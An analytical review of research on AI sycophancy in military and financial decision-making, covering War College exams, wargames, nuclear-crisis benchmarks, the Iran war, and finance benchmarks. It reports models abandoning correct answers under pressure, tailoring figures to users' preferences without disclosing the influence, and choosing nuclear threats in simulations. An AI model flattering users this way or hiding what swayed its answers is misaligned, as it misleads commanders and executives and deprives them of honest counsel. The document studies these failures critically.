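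*Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026), an article in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, describes a loop that begins when planners build assumptions into a system, such as that the enemy will act rationally. The historical training data reflect the same assumptions. The system can still generate surprising scenarios, but it gives them low confidence and leaves them in an annex. Busy commanders accept whatever fits their doctrine, and over time the system shows them fewer of these scenarios. Srivatsan says sycophancy amplifies this loop. For example, a commander who favours strikes over diplomacy gets lists of targets and never sees the other options.

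Much of that loop would operate without sycophancy. A system that underestimates the risk of a shipping strait closing may do so for both the commander and her deputy, so removing the sycophancy would not correct the error.

Srivatsan's remedies include a mode in which the model argues against the commander's plan, and an alarm that goes off when its output matches her preferences too closely. The alarm would be a nuisance with a commander who is right 45 times in 50. Srivatsan also suggests running several systems with different assumptions, which works only if the systems really differ. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking in a command.

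Under his most promising proposal, the commander would write down before the operation what observations would prove its main assumptions wrong. An officer outside the normal chain of command would also certify that she had considered the objections. Neither step relies on the model to be candid.

### An oral exam at the Army War College

The closest thing to a direct observation of capitulation in a military setting comes from an oral exam that senior officers take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that three faculty panels gave the exam to four commercial models, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in February and March 2026. The panels questioned the models aloud, asked follow-up questions of their own choosing, and graded them on the same scale as officers. All four passed, with Claude averaging an A and the others a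 B+.

Faculty noted that all the models gave way when challenged in follow-up questions instead of defending a position, a weakness the grades don't show. When an examiner pointed to a planning error, Claude replied without pause, "Of course. You're right." When the examiners told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational, it immediately agreed and promised to change them. Boyce and colleagues list yielding under pressure and sycophantic responses among their reasons for thinking these systems aren't ready for high-stakes roles.

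But a model should give way when the examiner is right, and Boyce and colleagues don't report how often the examiners were right. Claude may have made a real planning error. The eight examiners also knew they were questioning AI, and nobody counted how often each model gave way. ChatGPT sometimes had the opposite fault, and the faculty struggled to move it off an answer it had settled on. Officers under pressure can also give way, especially those who would rather move past a disagreement than argue with a professor.

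The exam would show whether a model corrects its mistakes or simply gives in to pressure if examiners challenged its good and bad answers in the same words, without giving reasons. A model that withdrew 90% of its bad answers and 20% of its good ones would mostly be correcting mistakes, while one that withdrew 90% of both would be giving in. The College has published its protocol, so another military school could add this step.

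### Wargames with and without AI

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in July 2025 that used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. In one, a team asked Donovan for a plan early in a game about the Pacific. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour later, one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

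That was automation bias, not sycophancy, because the plan came from the machine.

In the other exercise, student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so people don't always follow a model towards escalation. Both the students and Donovan left out Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered important. Nobody had expressed a view on Taiwan, so the model's omission wasn't a case of agreeing with someone. But a commander who had overlooked something similar might take such an omission as a sign that her plan was complete. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

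A wargame at the US Army's staff college had more favourable results. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes how 32 student officers played out a campaign in the Indo-Pacific on 12 November 2025. An AI model calculated the losses, supplies and new positions after each move. The officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed two at most. The AI-assisted officers also identified 40% more risks and "branches", meaning alternative ways the campaign could develop.

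In the sixth turn, the model found a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. A sycophantic adviser would probably leave out such unwelcome news. This supports the idea that a model can give a staff useful information even if it also tends to agree with them.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The account comes from instructors and students involved in the project, and it doesn't mention whether officers were randomly assigned to use the AI. Playing more turns also gives people more chances to notice risks, so speed alone might explain the 40%.

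The model's mistakes also tended to favour the officers' own side. The officers had to correct estimates of losses that were too optimistic, and to increase the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated enemy missile salvoes. Earlier versions had shown "unacceptable Blue bias", meaning bias towards the friendly side.

Blue bias could be sycophancy or a fixed preference. Letting a team playing the enemy use the same model would show which.

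Two features of the exercise probably protected the officers. They entered their moves in a standard table and the model replied in a set format, so they had little opportunity to say which plan they favoured. They could also check the results against tables of missile hit probabilities, whereas no such table exists for the chance that a foreign government will collapse.

### What crisis simulations test

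Researchers have also put models through many thousands of simulated crises, mostly to test how readily the models escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent example. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to test eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of those were threats.

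Jensen and colleagues posed the escalation scenarios with and without added sentences. One sentence stated that the crisis endangered the state's survival, and another raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often: DeepSeek by 8.3 percentage points, GPT by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1. Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

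These results measure sensitivity to framing, not agreement with a leader's stated belief. A threat to the state's survival is a fact about the situation that a good adviser should take into account. Nobody in those prompts says what they want to do, so the small effects don't show that a model would resist a president who had already decided to escalate.

The arms-control and proliferation scenarios come closer to testing whether models agree with leaders, because they include a local official's opinion. But all of those prompts include one, so there is no version without it for comparison. Jensen and colleagues have released the scenarios, so other researchers could rerun them with the opinion removed or reversed.

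The benchmark also shows why a single comparison between two officers can mislead. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on its user's opinion, and it recommends a strike at random in 60% of runs. If the commander and her deputy each ask once, there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that she will get a recommendation to strike and he will get one to wait, which would look exactly like flattery. If each asked 100 times, both should get about 60 recommendations to strike, whereas a flattering model might give her 80 and him 40.

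A simulation of the dispute over Greenland has a similar limit. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its normal level.

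The increase could be sensible, because a country that expects coercion has reason to respond more firmly. The models were also playing governments, so they had no leader to advise or agree with. But the games do show that the description of a crisis affects how models respond to it, and in real life a leader's own staff would often write that description.

Elbaum and Panter found that users can reduce escalation. They had a small model, Mistral 7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. They then changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

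| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told the model to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lowered the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lowered the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The additions made up fewer than 50 words of a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, because users can control the problem with little effort.

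Elbaum and Panter explain that their more successful instructions supply a context that "aligns with the responses the user would prefer". If a cautious user can cut escalation by more than half with one short instruction, an aggressive user might be able to raise it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter tested only instructions meant to reduce escalation, on one small model and with ten runs for each setting. Following an instruction to consider de-escalation isn't sycophancy, but a commander who asked only for ways to keep up the pressure would steer the model in much the same way.

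### The claim about the Iran war

The United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in early 2026. Critics have since accused Washington of underestimating Iran's resilience and overestimating the chance that its government would fall. Marcus suggests in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that flattery from AI may have contributed.

Marcus's self-described "hot take" begins with an overheard remark, paraphrased from memory, by a diplomat whose country was not a key participant. The diplomat said that the United States had presumably used AI in its strategy, and that AI seemed to have helped with operations but not with strategy. Marcus offers three possible reasons: AI understands the world poorly, copes badly with new situations, and flatters its users. Marcus writes only that it is "not altogether difficult to imagine" some senior defence officials succumbing to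 flattery. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Marcus offers no evidence that it happened.

Srivatsan makes the claim more firmly. He says AI tools aligned with commanders' preferences favoured scenarios of "contained escalation" and put the alternatives in annexes, labelled low confidence. He argues that planners therefore underestimated Iran's willingness to attack the Gulf's economy. This would be a clear case of selective support, but Srivatsan doesn't quote any of the scenarios or show that they would have differed for a commander with other preferences.

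The other incidents he describes involve different failures. American forces struck a school in Minab because the targeting system relied on satellite images from before the building became a school. At Central Command, AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour, which would leave a single reviewer less than 90 seconds for each. Systems that had learned from Iran's past behaviour did not predict that it would close the Strait of Hormuz. Even if all of this is accurate, the first two incidents concern how the United States fought the war, so they can't explain why it started the war.

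The public record points to a different explanation for the decision. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, American intelligence agencies warned of the risks, including to the Strait of Hormuz. In early February, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu came to Washington and argued that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. CIA Director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly dismissed it with a swear word. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the operational risks without recommending for or against. President Trump overruled the warnings and went to war.

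The article calls this "permission capture", meaning that a leader hears accurate warnings but prefers to listen to people who make action sound easy. It relies on press reports of private meetings, which may be incomplete, and doesn't mention AI. If its account is broadly right, a foreign leader had already encouraged the decision, so AI flattery isn't needed to explain it.

It also suggests that replacing a flattering model with a candid one might have changed nothing, because the president already had candid advisers and overruled their warnings. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026), which uses the run-up to the Iraq War as an example of confirmation bias, proposes building military AI as a partner for intellectual honesty instead of a compliant assistant. Such a partner can help only a leader willing to listen to it.

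The Iran case supports one part of the argument for catastrophe, that correction can fail even when the leader hears dissent in time. A president who can overrule the head of the CIA could also overrule anyone who objected to a chatbot's advice.

Public models' predictions about the war also fit poorly with the claim. In the memo that Alex de Waal requested for the World Peace Foundation, Claude put the chance of a rapid collapse of Iran's government at 10–15% and the chance of a prolonged regional war at 40–50%. It also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. A commenter on Marcus's article recalls that, just before the war, DeepSeek put the chance of installing a government acceptable to Washington at basically zero.

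Neither of these users told the model what they hoped to hear, so their results don't show what the model would have given a president with a strong leaning. De Waal could have tested that by asking for the memo twice more, once for a president convinced that the Iranian government would fall and once for one convinced it wouldn't.

No public document shows that a model shaped the decision to attack Iran. Neither Marcus nor Srivatsan cites one, and de Waal writes that he doesn't know what advice the president received. Planners in the Middle East reportedly used Anthropic's tools, which is evidence that AI helped with military work, but not evidence of who persuaded the president.

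Better records could settle such questions in future. The *Just Security* article proposes that Congress routinely receive a record of what the intelligence agencies concluded before a president used force, including their dissents and the assumptions behind the plan. If that record also included officials' questions to AI models and the answers, investigators could repeat each question with the opposite leaning and see whether the advice changed. Burke points out that messages on government systems aren't private, so some of these logs may already exist.

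## Financial and business decisions

Financial decisions are easier to study than military ones because researchers can check a forecast against a price or a calculation against a company's accounts. They have also recruited real executives as participants, which is rare in studies of flattering advice.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. In the procedure Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each person saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a second forecast.

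The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out less accurate than their first, and the peer group's turned out more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer group became less likely to do so.

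This is weak evidence about sycophancy. Flattery should push people further in whichever direction they already lean, and opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, as they could have in the charity experiment. A chatbot that was optimistic with everyone would raise the average, so the $5.11 increase looks more like general optimism. But the stock had been climbing, so it is quite possible that most of the executives were hopeful to begin with, in which case flattery could also have raised the average.

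Models seem to be optimistic about shares without encouragement. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models forecasting from past returns expected trends to continue too long, were too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models have their own investment preferences, such as for certain sectors, and often cling to a first judgement despite evidence against it, which is close to the opposite of flattery.

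Çelebi lists five explanations: ChatGPT extended the past trend, its detailed and confident answers impressed people, it lacks a person's nervousness about a soaring price, peers moderated one another, and a sophisticated tool made people feel they knew everything. None of these involves flattery, and an executive who gives way to an impressive answer is showing automation bias.

The accuracy result also depends on one stock in one month. If Nvidia finished the month below most people's forecasts, people who had raised their forecasts would look less accurate than those who had lowered them. If the stock had surged, the ChatGPT users might have looked more accurate. People may also have used decimals only because ChatGPT quoted prices to the cent and they copied them. Because everyone consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, the gap between the groups combines any harm from ChatGPT with any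 benefit from colleagues.

Still, this experiment comes closer than the others to comparing a chatbot with the people an executive would otherwise ask. It gives some reason to worry about executives who consult a model instead of colleagues, whether or not the model flatters them.

### Preferences in financial tasks

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, tested sycophancy directly in *The Price of Agreement* (2026). They asked eight models questions with known answers about companies' accounts and pressured them in three ways. In a rebuttal, the user said the model's answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a different, incorrect answer. In the third, the prompt included details of the user's beliefs, habits or past work that pointed away from the right answer.

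The table shows the percentage of correct answers on FinanceBench, a set of questions that come with the relevant company filings. In the last column, a second AI model tried to remove the biased information before it reached the first.

| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | User preference | Preference, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 | 71 |
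| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 | 61 |
| GLM-4.7 | 81 | 73 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 | 65 |

Preferences did far more damage than open disagreement. GPT-5.2 held its ground completely when the user contradicted it, yet lost 38 points when the prompt described what the user preferred. Filtering recovered between about half and 70% of what each model had lost. Extra personal detail was not the problem in itself, because accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% when the added information was harmless, such as that the user liked brief answers and read reports in dark mode. (The paper gives two conflicting figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a preference, 62% and 45%, so the table leaves it out.)

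Zhao and colleagues' second benchmark, Finance Agent, requires the model to find the documents itself. On this benchmark, a contradiction cut Kimi's accuracy from 50% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 62% to 36%. The researchers describe the damage from rebuttals and contradictions as low to modest, which understates these drops.

In one example of a preference, a user asks for Amazon's days payable outstanding in 2017, a measure of how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. According to the prompt, the user's team calculates it with a simplified formula that uses the year-end debt to suppliers instead of an average and ignores changes in inventory. A model that adopts this formula gives the wrong answer, even though its arithmetic is correct.

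It is debatable whether that is sycophancy. A firm can define its measures as it likes, and an assistant that uses the firm's definition could be doing its job, provided it states which definition it used. Deference is harder to defend in another example, where the prompt describes a senior analyst who has repeatedly reported AI assistants for calculating a growth rate above 18%, and who can approve or reject the firm's AI tools. The model can easily infer that the analyst would prefer a figure of 15–17%. This is also a rare test in which the user has power over the model's future as well as expertise, but measuring the effect of that power would require a version of the prompt without it.

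The models often did not disclose the influence. When the preference came from a stored memory of the user on Finance Agent, at least 95% of the wrong answers from each of four of the eight models did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored preferences in the prompt on that benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 65% to 54% when they came from memory, and it never acknowledged them in its wrong answers.

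These figures are probably near the worst case. Zhao and colleagues had another AI model read each question and its correct answer, then write whatever realistic preference seemed most likely to mislead. Few users' actual preferences would be as misleading. Labelling the preference as unreliable also helped some models a great deal, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score on FinanceBench from 55% to 83%, but DeepSeek's only from 32% to 35%.

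### Pressure to approve a fraud

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, expected to find dangerous flattery in cases of investment fraud but found almost none. Such flattery ought to be easy to find there, since victims often already want to hear that the scheme is real.

In the experiment, seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, answered questions about twelve investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six were frauds or implausible offers, such as a scheme promising 40% a year with no volatility. The user asked neutrally in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. The user then pressed the model in two more messages, for instance by claiming to have done the research or by citing other investors. An AI judge scored each warning from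 0 to 5.

For the six worst investments, warning scores averaged 4.57 with a neutral user and 4.64 with an enthusiastic one. Models switched to endorsing an investment in only 9 of 3,350 replies. The exception was GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, whose warning score fell by 2.33 points after the first round of pressure. Claude's and Gemini's warnings grew slightly stronger.

Powdthavee also had 1,201 American adults play the adviser. Before any pressure, they endorsed the bad investments 13–14% of the time, while the models never did. Under pressure, 16–26% of the people who had given a warning reported dropping it, compared with 0–8% for the models. The rates for people were lower when the AI judge assessed their replies, but there was still no sign that they did better than the models.

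These people were not professional advisers, and a bank's fraud team would presumably do much better. General caution also explains part of the models' advantage, since an adviser who never recommended anything would have an equally spotless record. The models endorsed the ordinary funds only 44% of the time, against 78% for the humans, although a fund that tracks the American stock market is a sensible investment.

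A company's instructions to its model can weaken these warnings. When Powdthavee told models to maximize user satisfaction, the warnings became 0.44 points milder, though they never disappeared.

### Why the two results can both be right

As in the multiple-choice tests, a user's opinion changes the model's answer only if it outweighs the model's initial view. If a model thinks a scheme is 1,000 times more likely to be a fraud than not, and the user's enthusiasm cuts those odds to a tenth, the model will still conclude that the scheme is a fraud. The same enthusiasm would reverse its judgement of a share it thought was only twice as likely to be overpriced as not.

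One of Powdthavee's results counts against this explanation. Pressure weakened warnings about the subtler schemes no more than warnings about the blatant ones. But even the subtler schemes were bad enough to draw strong warnings, and the experiment tested only two investments at each level.

Opinions seem more able to influence a model when the question has no clear answer. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave models 8,868 analysts' reports and asked whether the company's shares deserved a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. In one version, they replaced the analyst's rating in the first sentence with a false one and left the rest of the report unchanged. GPT-5 adopted the false rating 34% of the time and GPT-4 49%. Without seeing any rating, GPT-5 had given the same rating as the analyst in 87% of cases and GPT-4 in 90%, so they could have chosen the false rating on their own at most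 about 13% and 10% of the time.

The model deferred to a source there, not to the user. This still shows how little keeps a model from changing its answer, since the analysts' ratings were right only 33% of the time when Hu and Zhao compared them with later returns. Rating every share "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time.

How the user presents a belief probably matters at least as much. Powdthavee's investors gave an opinion on the question they were asking, which the model could dispute. In the Amazon example, the user's belief was part of the method, and the model used it without having to agree with it. Botas and colleagues found the same difference when models challenged a doubtful claim in conversation but then left it unchallenged in a document they had been told to write.

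Another reason, Powdthavee suggests, is that developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user. Any such training would cover investment scams, but a calculation with generous assumptions looks like ordinary office work, so the training might never affect it.

### A stress test built on a belief

A bank's stress test estimates how much it would lose if markets turned against it. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its own capital and holds $60 billion of bonds, bought mostly with borrowed money. The position makes a modest profit in most years but could ruin the bank in a bad one, the same imbalance between gain and loss as in the commander's strike. The chief risk officer believes the position is safe. He tells an adviser model that the bonds are well hedged and easy to sell, and asks it to prepare a stress test for the board on that basis.

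The loss depends on how far bond prices fall, how much further they fall if the bank has to sell in a hurry, and what share of the loss the hedges cover:

loss = $60 billion × (market fall + extra fall from selling) × (1 − share hedged)

The first row below uses assumptions that suit the officer's belief. Each later row makes one assumption more cautious and keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Market fall | Extra fall from selling | Share hedged | Loss |
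|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's belief | 4% | 0% | 50% | $1.2 billion |
| A longer price history | 8% | 0% | 50% | $2.4 billion |
| Hedges that partly fail | 8% | 0% | 25% | $3.6 billion |
| A hurried sale | 8% | 4% | 25% | $5.4 billion |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the bank keeps three quarters of its capital in the first row and is insolvent in the last.

The model could tilt the result at each of these choices. It could base the market fall on the past ten years, which were calm, instead of the past thirty. It could judge the hedges by how they perform on normal days, and assume that bonds that usually sell easily always will. It also writes the summary, so it could describe the first row as a severe test and put the last row in an appendix, or never calculate it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) describes this general tendency of models to fit their answers to assumptions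 built into a prompt, at the expense of more balanced or critical answers.

If the officer dictates every assumption, the model that runs the numbers is following instructions, and its only fault is failing to flag those assumptions. It is sycophantic if he leaves some assumptions open and it chooses values he would like. The two-officer comparison would reveal this. If the model assumes a market fall of 4% for him but 8% for his deputy, who says the position worries her, it is basing the assumption on the user's attitude instead of on the market.

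It would help if the officer asked a question instead, since models agree more with statements. The gap was 24 percentage points in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, according to the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella in *AI sycophancy: When leaders are told what they want to hear*. A safer request would be "How much could we lose, and which assumptions matter most?" But a neutral question may not be enough if the bank's system has stored a note that he prefers ten-year histories.

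Several things could still contain the loss. A separate team at the bank may rerun the test with its own assumptions, and the bank may limit the size of any position. In many countries, supervisors also run stress tests with scenarios they choose, which don't depend on the officer's belief. Nervous lenders may demand more collateral while the bank can still afford it, though the same demand in a falling market could force the hurried sale.

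These checks protect the bank only if they don't start from the officer's report. If they all rely on the report's assumptions, they could all miss the same problem, as several copies of one assistant could.

Even if every check fails, the collapse of one bank mostly hurts its shareholders, its staff and some of its lenders. The damage becomes catastrophic if many banks hold similar positions and have to sell together, because each sale lowers the price for the rest. Flattery could contribute to that without any shared error in the models. In a boom, most risk officers lean the same way, so assistants that agreed with their users would tend to approve the same position at every bank. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports a related worry among central bankers. In a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a research group, their main concern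 about AI was that the behaviour it drives could "accelerate future crises".

### What firms and central banks use models for

Kompella cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, which found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. In Japan, more than 90% of financial institutions use generative AI, according to a Bank of Japan survey covered in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Neither figure separates major decisions, such as buying a rival company, from minor ones, such as how to word an email.

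Kompella gives the example of a chief executive who asks a model to build the case for acquiring a fast-growing company, using evidence that a supporter of the deal has picked. The model supplies a valuation, and the precise number hides how one-sided the request was. The danger is plausible, but Kompella doesn't present the example as a real case.

Central banks are more open about their methods, and much of the AI closest to their interest-rate decisions can't adjust its output to please anyone. A machine-learning model has helped the European Central Bank prepare those decisions since late 2022, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). The Czech National Bank forecasts inflation with a statistical method called quantile regression forests, as its governor described in *Governor's Lecture at MIT* (Michl, 2026). Tools like these turn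 economic data into a forecast without a conversation in which a governor could reveal the result he or she hopes for.

Chatbots are further from the decision but still connected to it. The Star's *Australia's central bank exploring how AI can affect economy, governor says* (2025) reports that Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to set monetary policy. In the same speech, she said the bank had begun testing a chatbot called RBAPubChat. Capital Brief's *RBA's Michele Bullock reveals in-house AI chatbot 'RBAPubChat'* describes it as a way for staff to put policy questions to nearly 20,000 of the bank's documents. The RBA's *AI Transparency Statement* lists analysis that supports the staff who advise decision-makers among the bank's uses of AI. A governor could therefore receive the chatbot's slant in a briefing without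 ever using the chatbot.

The clearest case of a central banker personally using AI has low stakes. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, uses AI to check how people will perceive his speeches and whether the speeches strike the right balance between "dovish" (favouring lower interest rates) and "hawkish" (favouring higher ones), according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025). A flattering model might tell him a speech was balanced because he hoped it was. Markets might then misread his intentions for a day or two, but he could correct that with another speech.

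In the same forum's survey, more than 60% of central banks said AI did not yet support their core operations. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) reports that the banks keep AI away from decisions with financial or political consequences. The survey is a year old, and the banks' use of AI has probably grown since. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, raises the harder question of who is accountable for a judgement when AI has shaped the information behind it.

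None of these accounts describes a major loss caused by a model's flattery, or shows what a finance minister or a company's board has asked a model. That is weak reassurance, because firms rarely publish such conversations. If the bank with the $60 billion position failed, an investigator with only the final stress test would see overly optimistic assumptions but couldn't tell whether the officer or the model had chosen them.
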